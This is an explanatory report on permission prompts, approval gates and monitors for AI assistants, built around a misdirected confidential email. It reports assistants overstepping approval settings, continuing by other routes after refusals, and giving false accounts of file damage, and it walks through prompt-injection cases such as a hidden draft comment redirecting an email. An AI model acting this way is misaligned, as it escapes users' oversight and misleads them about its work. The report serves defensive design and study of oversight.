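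These results apply to the models available in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers their successors. A newer model may well resist more attacks, but a company can't know in advance which email will contain a successful one.

The competitors had to hijack an assistant without its user noticing. An assistant that has followed hidden instructions may therefore give its user an ordinary report, and it could describe a pending email just as misleadingly. The gate should therefore build its approval prompt from the held tool call. If a comment in a draft has led the assistant to address the agreement to someone new, the manager still sees that address, whatever the assistant has written about it.

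The gate holds an email to an unknown address whether a stranger's instructions or an honest mistake produced it, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But it protects the agreement only if the rules require it to hold the email and the manager then refuses to send it. OpenAI's human testers found that attacks on dots typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques that combined several apps. A standing rule that allows all outgoing email would be one such permissive instruction, and it would also remove the gate's protection.

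### Do people write good rules?

In theory, standing rules protect people better than constant prompts, because the manager can write them when she has time to think and they don't depend on her staying alert. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, for example reading the user's private messages, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the assistant's permissions worked in one of three ways:

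- One group approved or refused every action.
- A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant.
- A third group first set rules of allow, ask or never for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

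| | Approving each action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach carried out per person (out of 7) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

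After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs, so none of them prevented overreach just by blocking everything. The rules cut prompts by 40% but did not reliably save time.

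The result was poor mainly because most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The assistant then asked participants for approval during the day, and they usually said yes.

Yan followed all 245 cases of overreach in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The assistant therefore carried out 148 overreach actions, most of them with a participant's approval.

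The gap between the groups comes almost entirely from these approvals. If people with standing rules had approved prompts at the same 40.3% rate as people who were asked about every action, the assistant would have carried out about 95 overreach actions instead of 148. The rules would then have blocked 61%, nearly the same share as asking about every action.

Part of the difference in approval rates could arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But counting all 31 automatic blocks as refusals still gives an approval rate of 58%. This selection can't explain the overall difference of 20.1 points, because that figure includes everyone.

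Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so it is unclear why they approved more often after writing rules. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, or that being asked was itself the protection they had chosen. In 24 cases, people said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, then approved it.

Access to private information is the permission category closest to a confidential file. Every action in this category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Another 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". When the assistant then asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 who had chosen "ask" approved, compared with 12 of the 34 participants who were asked to approve every action. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants couldn't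 know in advance which actions each rule would cover. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, which suggests that asking users how safe they feel is a poor way to test a gate.

The study has limits as evidence about the severance agreement. The day was simulated, participants spent about eleven minutes on the study, and nobody could lose anything. The four categories were broad, and participants might have chosen "ask" less often if the rules had been more precise. The three designs also differed in more than who wrote the rules, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing them.

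Yan also added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the difference from approving each action was larger, at 25.0 points, but the group had only 16 people.

Overreach is also not always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it. The call doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because without it people with standing rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people asked to approve each action. But the 60% in the table can't replace the 17% detection rate used earlier for a wrong send, because some of the overreach may have been welcome and because actions such as "post publicly that you're going traveling" are obviously outside the task, while the wrong M. Chen looks like the right one.

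A company's permission rules should settle whether an action is allowed, as the rules suggested earlier for the pay sheet and the monthly payroll file do. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer to turn them into a rule for that recipient alone. It could also show people, before they choose "ask", which actions they would have to approve and how often.

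### What existing permission systems offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users control what an assistant may do. They looked for three qualities:

- Twelve systems reduced the work for the user, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting them from the request.
- Eleven based their rules on formal methods, so that software can check that a rule is well formed.
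- Twelve enforced rules deterministically, either with ordinary code that gives the same result every time or by asking the user.

No system had all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting because this code is a small part of the whole assistant.

The convenient options have their own problems. A system that predicts its rules from the request "send it to M. Chen" may allow emails to anyone with that name. If a language model turns the manager's plain-language rules into code, the code can contain mistakes, and a prompt injection may be able to influence it. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned from users' answers but offered no way to undo what they had learned, so one careless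 approval could affect many later jobs.

The five commercial products that Michael and Roesner tested did better at letting people change their settings. Otherwise, they tended to offer either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users could hardly see or control. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether.

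A draft is fairly harmless, but the label implied a gate outside the model, and the software left the decision to a model. These products change quickly, and OpenAI now lets users turn off approval prompts for some apps, so a company should test its own settings. It can ask the assistant to email a dummy file to an outside address and check whether the assistant waits for approval before sending it.

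### Following the data to its recipient

A gate that checks only the tool call can read an email's address and text, but it can't detect that a sentence in the covering note came from the pay sheet. Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along whenever software copies or combines the data.

In a simple version, each label lists the people who may receive the data. Anything made from two sources may go only to people who may receive both. If R(x) is the set of permitted recipients of x, then for a covering note based on the agreement and the pay sheet:

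R(note) = R(agreement) ∩ R(pay sheet)

Suppose the agreement may go to the manager, the employee and the lawyer, and the pay sheet only to the manager. The note may then go only to the manager. If the assistant tries to email it to the lawyer, the gate blocks the email, even if the wording looks harmless. The gate would also block an email sending the agreement to the supplier, because his address is on neither list. It makes both decisions without human approval.

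A language model's output can depend on anything it has read. Once the model has opened the pay sheet, a cautious system therefore has to put the strictest label on everything the model writes afterwards. Opening the pay sheet once, without needing to, would then block every email for the rest of the job.

CaMeL, one of the designs that Michael and Roesner discuss, reduces this problem by dividing the work between two models. One model gets the manager's request but none of the files. It writes a short program that finds the agreement, looks up the lawyer's address, encrypts the file and sends it. The other model reads the files and returns specific facts, such as which draft is the latest, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before every tool call.

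A hidden comment in a draft can only reach the model that reads files. It may make that model return a false answer, but it can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the folder to a stranger. If the false answer is an email address, the software can refuse to use it because a record of the data's origins, or lineage, shows that the address came from a draft and not from the manager's address book. The confirmation screen can also display this record to help the person reviewing the request.

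This protection makes the assistant less flexible. The first model writes its program before anyone has opened the folder, so the program may not allow for three drafts of the file or two people named Chen. Michael and Roesner also note that CaMeL and a related design, FIDES, have built-in security policies, so individual users can't set their own. PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES, lets users decide on exceptions but asks about them on every request, so users again see prompts that the labels could have made unnecessary.

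The gate also depends on someone writing the lists of recipients correctly. If the manager puts the supplier's address on the agreement's list by mistake, the gate will let the agreement go to the supplier. It won't catch a wrong draft either, since all three drafts have the same permitted recipients. Checking outgoing email, like encrypting it, happens too late to keep the files from the assistant's provider. Of the 21 systems in the survey, only GAAP accounts for that.

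Even so, information-flow control deals well with a familiar name paired with the wrong address and a pay figure in an otherwise ordinary sentence, two mistakes that a person is likely to miss. The manager could then get a prompt only when a recipient is not on the list, and would only need to check whether that person should have the file and whether it is the right draft.

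## What the confirmation screen shows

Most confirmation prompts leave out facts the manager needs to judge whether a recipient should have a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 assistant products ask users to approve actions while the assistant works. Users typically approve or reject one operation at a time, so they see the next step and little of what led up to it.

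*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example of what a confirmation screen can hide. A user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

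The paper calls this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

A cumulative violation can happen without an attacker. Suppose the right M. Chen asks for background on the severance terms, and the assistant writes a one-page summary using the pay sheet. The manager then gets a request to send "background.pdf" to the company's lawyer and sees no reason on the screen to refuse.

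### Four screens for the same decision

The paper, published in November 2026, tests a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The 960 decisions covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

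The screens differed as follows:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact details of the tool call.
- The full log also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the assistant had done, in order of time.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It put the user's restriction at the top, showed the file's history beside the pending action, and stated the combined effect just above the buttons.

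In the invoice example, that statement shows the reviewer that the assistant built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the approved auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction, and can open the recorded steps behind it.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
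|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Replacing the conventional prompt with the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts into a ledger cut them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and scenarios. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals.

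People probably decided faster with the ledger than with the log, by about 5.4 seconds (interval 0.1 to 11.0). Both screens were much more tiring than the conventional prompt. They scored 43.0 and 44.3 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the prompt.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may compress too much when one file was the source for a second, which was the source for a third.

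The ledger was safer partly because people refused more requests of every kind. They approved legitimate requests 5.8 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. If the study's rates applied to 10,000 sends, 100 of them wrong, the ledger would stop about 31 more wrong sends and hold up about 578 more correct ones. This would cost about $5,700, counting the earlier $5 per needless refusal and a dollar a minute for the 17 extra seconds of reading per request. The ledger would then be worth using for any file whose disclosure would do more than about $185 of damage, and disclosing the severance agreement would do many times that.

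The study's rates will not carry over to an office. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, while the manager may see a hundred safe requests before an unsafe one. The researchers also describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance. The ranking of the screens is more believable than the percentages, though the order of the top two is uncertain.

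### Where the statement of consequences comes from

In the study with volunteers, every statement on the ledger was correct. In real use, software called the lineage monitor has to work out what the assistant made each file from. The researchers tested the monitor separately.

The monitor records the tool calls the assistant actually makes and ignores the assistant's own account of them. Whenever the assistant writes a new file, the monitor gives it the combined history of everything the assistant used:

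history(new file) ⊇ history(source 1) ∪ history(source 2) ∪ …

This history grows when the assistant combines sources, whereas the recipient lists described earlier shrink. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restrictions and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that part of the history is missing, which the monitor doesn't treat as evidence of safety.

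The researchers tested it on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless cases. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It flagged 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. On the harmless cases, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" for 2.

The monitor then served as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, with no person involved. The assistants ran on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in 120 attack runs each. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the unauthorised action went through from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each assistant also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless jobs with the gate.

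The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files, 30 without the comparison with the user's own restriction, and 16 without a memory of earlier steps. Removing the comparison with the user's restriction also tripled false alarms. A general warning that a file "may contain sensitive data" is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user prohibited. When the researchers hid part of the activity records, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and because it blocked unknowns, the completion rate for harmless jobs fell to 76.7%. Missing records are likely in an ordinary office, where people also edit files by hand and move them between programs that don't share a history.

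These results suggest that software should block the violations it can recognise instead of asking the manager to decide. People using the ledger still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations. If the monitor catches 86.2% of violations and the manager refuses 72.5% of those, together they stop about 63%, plus any she refuses without an alert. Blocking every alert would stop 86.2%. Her time is better spent on the unknowns, which the monitor can't resolve but she can check by opening the file.

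### A faster display that made people too confident

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the related problem of how people check an assistant's finished work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft assistant that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at once while the assistant displayed its plan, each action, screenshots and summaries. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Collecting a restaurant-style list of tuna appetisers from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten, and comparing the price of aquarium passes with day tickets went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only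 three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained two.

The second study compared three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the steps the assistant had taken, a written answer linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what the task required and what the assistant had assumed. When the assistant's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only a rough guide. Participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the assistant's process looked reasonable. For the severance agreement, "searched the folder, compared the drafts, found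 M. Chen in contacts, encrypted the file" is a reasonable process, but the file can still go to the wrong company.

In the third study, a new display added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the old display and four with the new one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

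The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct decisions came from rejecting two fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The interval around that effect only just excludes zero, as expected with so few people.

The ledger seemed to have the opposite effect on participants' confidence, which matched their accuracy slightly better than with the full log. One likely reason is that the two displays used different sources. Grunde-McLaughlin's team prepared the new display from the assistant's own account, so if the assistant wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. The ledger relied on a separate record and gave no verdict. But its participants never saw a false statement, and the ledger's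 designers call for a study of whether people would catch one. Until then, it would be unwise to put a green tick beside "Recipient: the company's lawyer".

### Commands and their effects

Many prompts describe an action accurately but leave the user unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding assistants damaging or leaking files. Problems with the user's review were one of the causes in 105 of them, including the 31 mentioned earlier in which a prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

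In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched for the result. Codex could have shown the change in two short lines. The prompt also included an option to let Codex run the editing command on any file in future without asking.

Short commands can be worse. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, including code that reads a password file. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents reported checking the file that a request names and 25.2% focused on the command or title, but neither check would reveal what setup.py does.

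Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, so they don't measure how often prompts mislead people. They do show that users often can't rely on the assistant to explain the effects afterwards. In reports that described the assistant's reaction to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

The paper's remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an assistant's changes in a separate layer until the user has seen the results and accepts them. In 8 of 11 test jobs with hidden side effects, assistants noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. YoloFS asks for approval in advance only for actions it can't undo, such as reading a private key, and its prompt names the file instead of the command.

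For email, the gate described earlier can work similarly, holding the exact message until the manager has inspected it, so that she approves a finished email rather than a proposal to write one.

### Two prompts for the severance agreement

Suppose the assistant has chosen the supplier instead of the lawyer. It has also opened the pay sheet before writing the covering note. A poor prompt might look like this:

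> **Allow the assistant to send an email?**
>
> I've encrypted the severance agreement and it's ready to go to M. Chen, as you asked.
>
> Allow | Always allow | Deny

The manager cannot find either mistake from this screen. The assistant wrote the description based on its own choice of Chen, which it treats as correct. The words "As you asked" present the email as her own request, which encourages her to approve it. Choosing "Always allow" would remove the prompt from every later email.

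A better prompt takes its facts from the held tool call, the company directory and the lineage record:

| Send one file outside the company? | |
|---|---|
| To | M. Chen, **Northgate Office Supplies** (supplier), m.chen@northgate.example. No other recipients |
| You asked | "Encrypt the severance agreement and send it to our outside lawyer, M. Chen" |
| File | documents-0412.zip, an encrypted copy of the third draft (open) |
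| Made from | The third draft, last saved yesterday at 16:10 |
| Covering note | Four lines, written after the assistant opened the pay sheet (open) |
| Your rule | Nothing from the pay sheet may leave the personnel department |
| Access | Northgate can keep this file permanently, but can't open it until you release the password |
| Your choices | Send / Change recipient, file or note / Don't send / Stop the whole job |
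| No answer by 18:00 | The file stays here and this request expires |

The screen now shows "supplier" directly above "our outside lawyer", so the manager doesn't have to remember what she asked for at nine that morning or recognise an address. If a standing rule or the lineage monitor could settle either problem, the software should already have blocked the email, so this screen is for cases they can't settle. For example, the software may be unable to tell whether anything in the four-line note came from the pay sheet.

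"Open" should display the file that will actually go out, which the software can do by decrypting its own copy. The line about access shows whether the action can be undone, which Salerno and colleagues recommend including in permission prompts. Any comment from the assistant should go at the bottom, under a label such as "Assistant's explanation, not checked".

The choice to change the request matters because refusing it stops the action without correcting it. In the first Magentic-UI study, four of the twelve participants wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting what the assistant proposed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button that lets the user edit the details of an action before approving it. Here, the manager could pick the other Chen from the directory, and the software would redraw the whole screen for the new recipient before letting her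 send.

"Don't send" and "Stop the whole job" are separate options because an assistant may respond to a refusal by finding another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. If the manager refuses because the address is wrong, the assistant can reasonably look for the right one, but it should not try sending a link instead if she refuses because the employee has withdrawn from the settlement.

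People seem to engage more when there is something to change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people expect to revise a plan and most single actions are probably harmless. Still, a prompt about a whole outcome gives the manager more to disagree with than one about a command.

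### Designs meant to hold attention

The better prompt helps only if she reads it. The median decision with the ledger took 33 seconds, and people may spend less time on a repeated message. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, describes an experiment in which attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. People read perhaps eight words in two seconds, so the recipient's organisation belongs on the first line, ahead of anything about encryption.

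Designers have tried to slow this decline by changing how a warning looks. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain imaging, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment. People followed permission warnings less and less over the three weeks. When the warnings changed their appearance, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. Hollingshead (2018), in a university summary of the research, reports 20% greater adherence with the changing warnings.

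This is the best evidence for any of the attention-holding designs, because it comes from following people over three weeks of ordinary use. It is still a limited guide to confidential email, because people stay in a job for much longer than that and may eventually get used to the variations too. Checking a recipient is also harder than following a warning. A new colour might make the manager look at the prompt but not compare "supplier" with "lawyer".

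*The Fog of Warnings* suggests a more modest change, which is to make security warnings distinct from ordinary notifications. Its three experiments, two of them in the field, showed that people who are used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. Giving warnings a different look, or requiring a different kind of response, reduced this effect. A prompt about sending a file outside the company should therefore not resemble the message that a report is ready, or appear in the same corner of the screen. Its fields can stay in the same order so that the manager knows where to find the recipient.

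Typed confirmation makes the user type something before the action can continue. Typing "SEND" would soon become as automatic as clicking. A more useful version would, before showing the manager the assistant's choice, ask her which organisation should receive the file. She would type the law firm's name, and the software would compare it with the assistant's choice, Northgate Office Supplies.

The evidence for this is indirect. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people had to think about a problem before seeing an AI system's recommendation. This can reduce reliance on wrong advice, though it often makes the tool harder to use. The paper also compares a tool that unlocks once the user has engaged with the task with one that unlocks after a similar wait regardless. A similar comparison would suit approval prompts. Without a group that only waits, an experiment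 on typed confirmation couldn't separate the benefit of typing from the benefit of taking longer.

Ten seconds of typing costs about 17 cents at a dollar a minute. The severance agreement has an expected loss of $500 per send, so the typing would pay for itself if it caught just one more of every 3,000 wrong sends. That calculation doesn't hold for an internal share worth $100, and asking for typed answers everywhere would teach people to paste them.

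A forced delay, in which the "Send" button stays grey for some seconds, is the weakest of the three. It gives the manager time to read but doesn't give her a reason to, and she can look at another window until the button works. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research on brief pauses in conversations with AI systems, where too little friction left users skimming and too much burdened them unnecessarily. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tried long waits before showing a chatbot's answer but left them out of its final set of frictions, as it considered them better suited to discouraging people from using a product. A long wait could push people to turn off approval prompts.

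### Approving from a phone

An always-on assistant will often finish preparing the email while the manager is on a train. The simplest way to reach her is a chat message asking her to reply "yes". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that this is weak protection because the assistant writes the question and can also write to the channel where the answer arrives. If two requests are waiting, it is also unclear which one her "yes" approves.

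They propose sending an approval card to her phone. Separate software would create the card from the held tool call, as the gate described earlier does, and she would approve that one action with a passkey. They base this on the European rule for online payments, which requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code become invalid if either changes.

The researchers tested the card on simulated reviewers and 15 language models acting as reviewers, not on people. The models caught 30% of the harmful actions when they read the assistant's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but the researchers attribute most of those refusals to a flaw in the test material. Moving the approval to a second device had no measurable benefit over showing a trustworthy card on the original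 computer. A phone is therefore useful mainly because the manager has it with her, and a phone message in the assistant's own words has the same fault as the poor prompt above.

A phone also has less room, so a notification might display "Send severance agreement to M. Ch…" above an "Approve" button. This hides the organisation and shows the most sensitive fact to anyone who can see the locked screen. The notification should show only that a request is waiting, and buttons should appear only after she unlocks the phone and opens the full card. If she can't read the attachment comfortably on a small screen, she needs a button to save the request until she is back at her desk.

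Sometimes she won't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that the prompt make clear what happens then, and that the assistant pause instead of proceeding. She may approve, but her battery may also be flat, or she may have seen the word "supplier" and be trying to call the office. If the software treated silence as approval, any mistake the assistant made while she was asleep would go out unchecked.

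In the earlier example, waiting half a day cost $50 and a careful review prevented $250 of expected loss, so the wait is worthwhile if the reviewer checks the request carefully. If she returns to forty requests and approves them all without looking, the wait prevents no loss. The software should therefore merge duplicate requests, limit how many can wait at once, and not pressure her into approving by sending reminders every ten minutes.

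The request should expire when the deadline passes. The assistant can keep the draft and the encrypted copy, and prepare a new card when the manager returns. If the agreement has to go out that night, the prompt can go to a colleague she named beforehand who knows which Chen is the lawyer.

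## Why people approve without checking

A manager may press "Send" even when the confirmation screen shows "supplier" directly above "our outside lawyer". Psychologists studied lapses like this long before AI assistants existed, and their work suggests at least four causes. Each depends on something different, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four causes

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. By the fortieth approval prompt of the week, the manager recognises the box and clicks before reading the address. Much of the evidence comes from the security-warning research described earlier, in which people looked at warnings for less time after only a few exposures. One software practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike.

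Complacency means failing to monitor a system because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems, and found complacency when their other tasks competed with the automated one for attention. The manager is in that position because she handed over the email so she could work on something else.

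Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Here the manager reads the prompt, but she treats the assistant's choice of M. Chen as evidence that this is the right M. Chen. She may also overlook a problem because the assistant hasn't mentioned one. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, like complacency, is partly a failure of attention, so the two overlap and experiments can't always separate them.

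The last cause is that bad cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When almost every image is harmless, people learn to give up the search sooner. The manager could be alert and suspicious of her assistant and still stop checking too soon.

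Changing how a prompt looks should help with habituation but not with automation bias. Wrong recipients will also still be rare, whatever the screen looks like.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous action in an approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

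Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

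| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, about 5%. Some commands were evidently hard for both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but habituation to the session's own prompts can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, expected nothing dangerous in a paid study, or not understood the command. Anthropic doesn't report how many would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked, so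 it's unclear how many approved it without looking and how many looked and saw nothing wrong.

### How far the result carries

The testers had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, because the files in the test environment belonged to nobody. The manager would have to explain a misdirected severance agreement to the employee, which should make her more careful than the testers were. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and she will usually be alone when she sees the prompt.

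The tasks also differ. The manager's mistake may be harder to spot than a dangerous command is for someone who understands the command, because the supplier's address looks much like the lawyer's. But it may be easier to spot if the prompt names the company, because she needs no technical knowledge to see that a severance agreement shouldn't go to a stationery supplier. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether her chance of catching the mistake is higher or lower than 13.6%.

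Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone would catch about one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven would catch them all. In the second case, a company could improve its reviews a great deal by choosing the right reviewers. The experiment also can't show whether people become more alert after catching something.

The fall from 17% to 5% has a similar weakness, since the two rates come from different groups of people rather than the same people over time. Someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. Suppose that half the testers were careful, caught 29% of dangerous commands and finished after 40 prompts, while the other half caught 5% and went on to 80. The rate would be 17% early and 5% late even if nobody's attention declined. Habituation probably accounts for part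 of the fall, given the research on warnings, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random or compared similar testers.

Anthropic also had a product to justify. It published the experiment when announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, its coding assistant, a change that lets the assistant work longer without interruption. This doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it is a reason to look at what Anthropic chose to compare. The announcement leaves out how often the testers refused harmless commands and how often the automated reviewer blocked them in this experiment. Those rates matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic partly fills this gap by reporting needless blocks on 0.4% of ordinary actions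 by its own staff.

The same post makes more cautious claims about human reviewers than the later announcement does. It calls automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In the announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6% therefore measures how a large group of people reviewed actions when they had no particular reason to take care, and a more careful person might do better.

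Other experiments have found much higher refusal rates. In the study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, volunteers shown a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. The rarity of dangerous commands could explain much of the gap, though the tasks and participants also differed.

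Anthropic's early and late rates match the two values of d used in the earlier calculations, 0.17 and 0.05. If the manager caught 45% of wrong sends instead of 17%, the remaining expected loss on the severance agreement would fall from $415 to $275.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, though the figure in the engineering post was 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, but accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

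The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9% of prompts. Users who refuse 3% are refusing thirty prompts for every harmful one, perhaps because they dislike the assistant's approach or have changed their minds. But someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would have the same approval rate as those users and would let through 97% of the harmful ones. Planting harmful prompts helps tell these people apart because it is then known which prompts they should have refused.

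The approval rate also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. About 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. If every user were still prompted for every action, the rate would probably be even higher.

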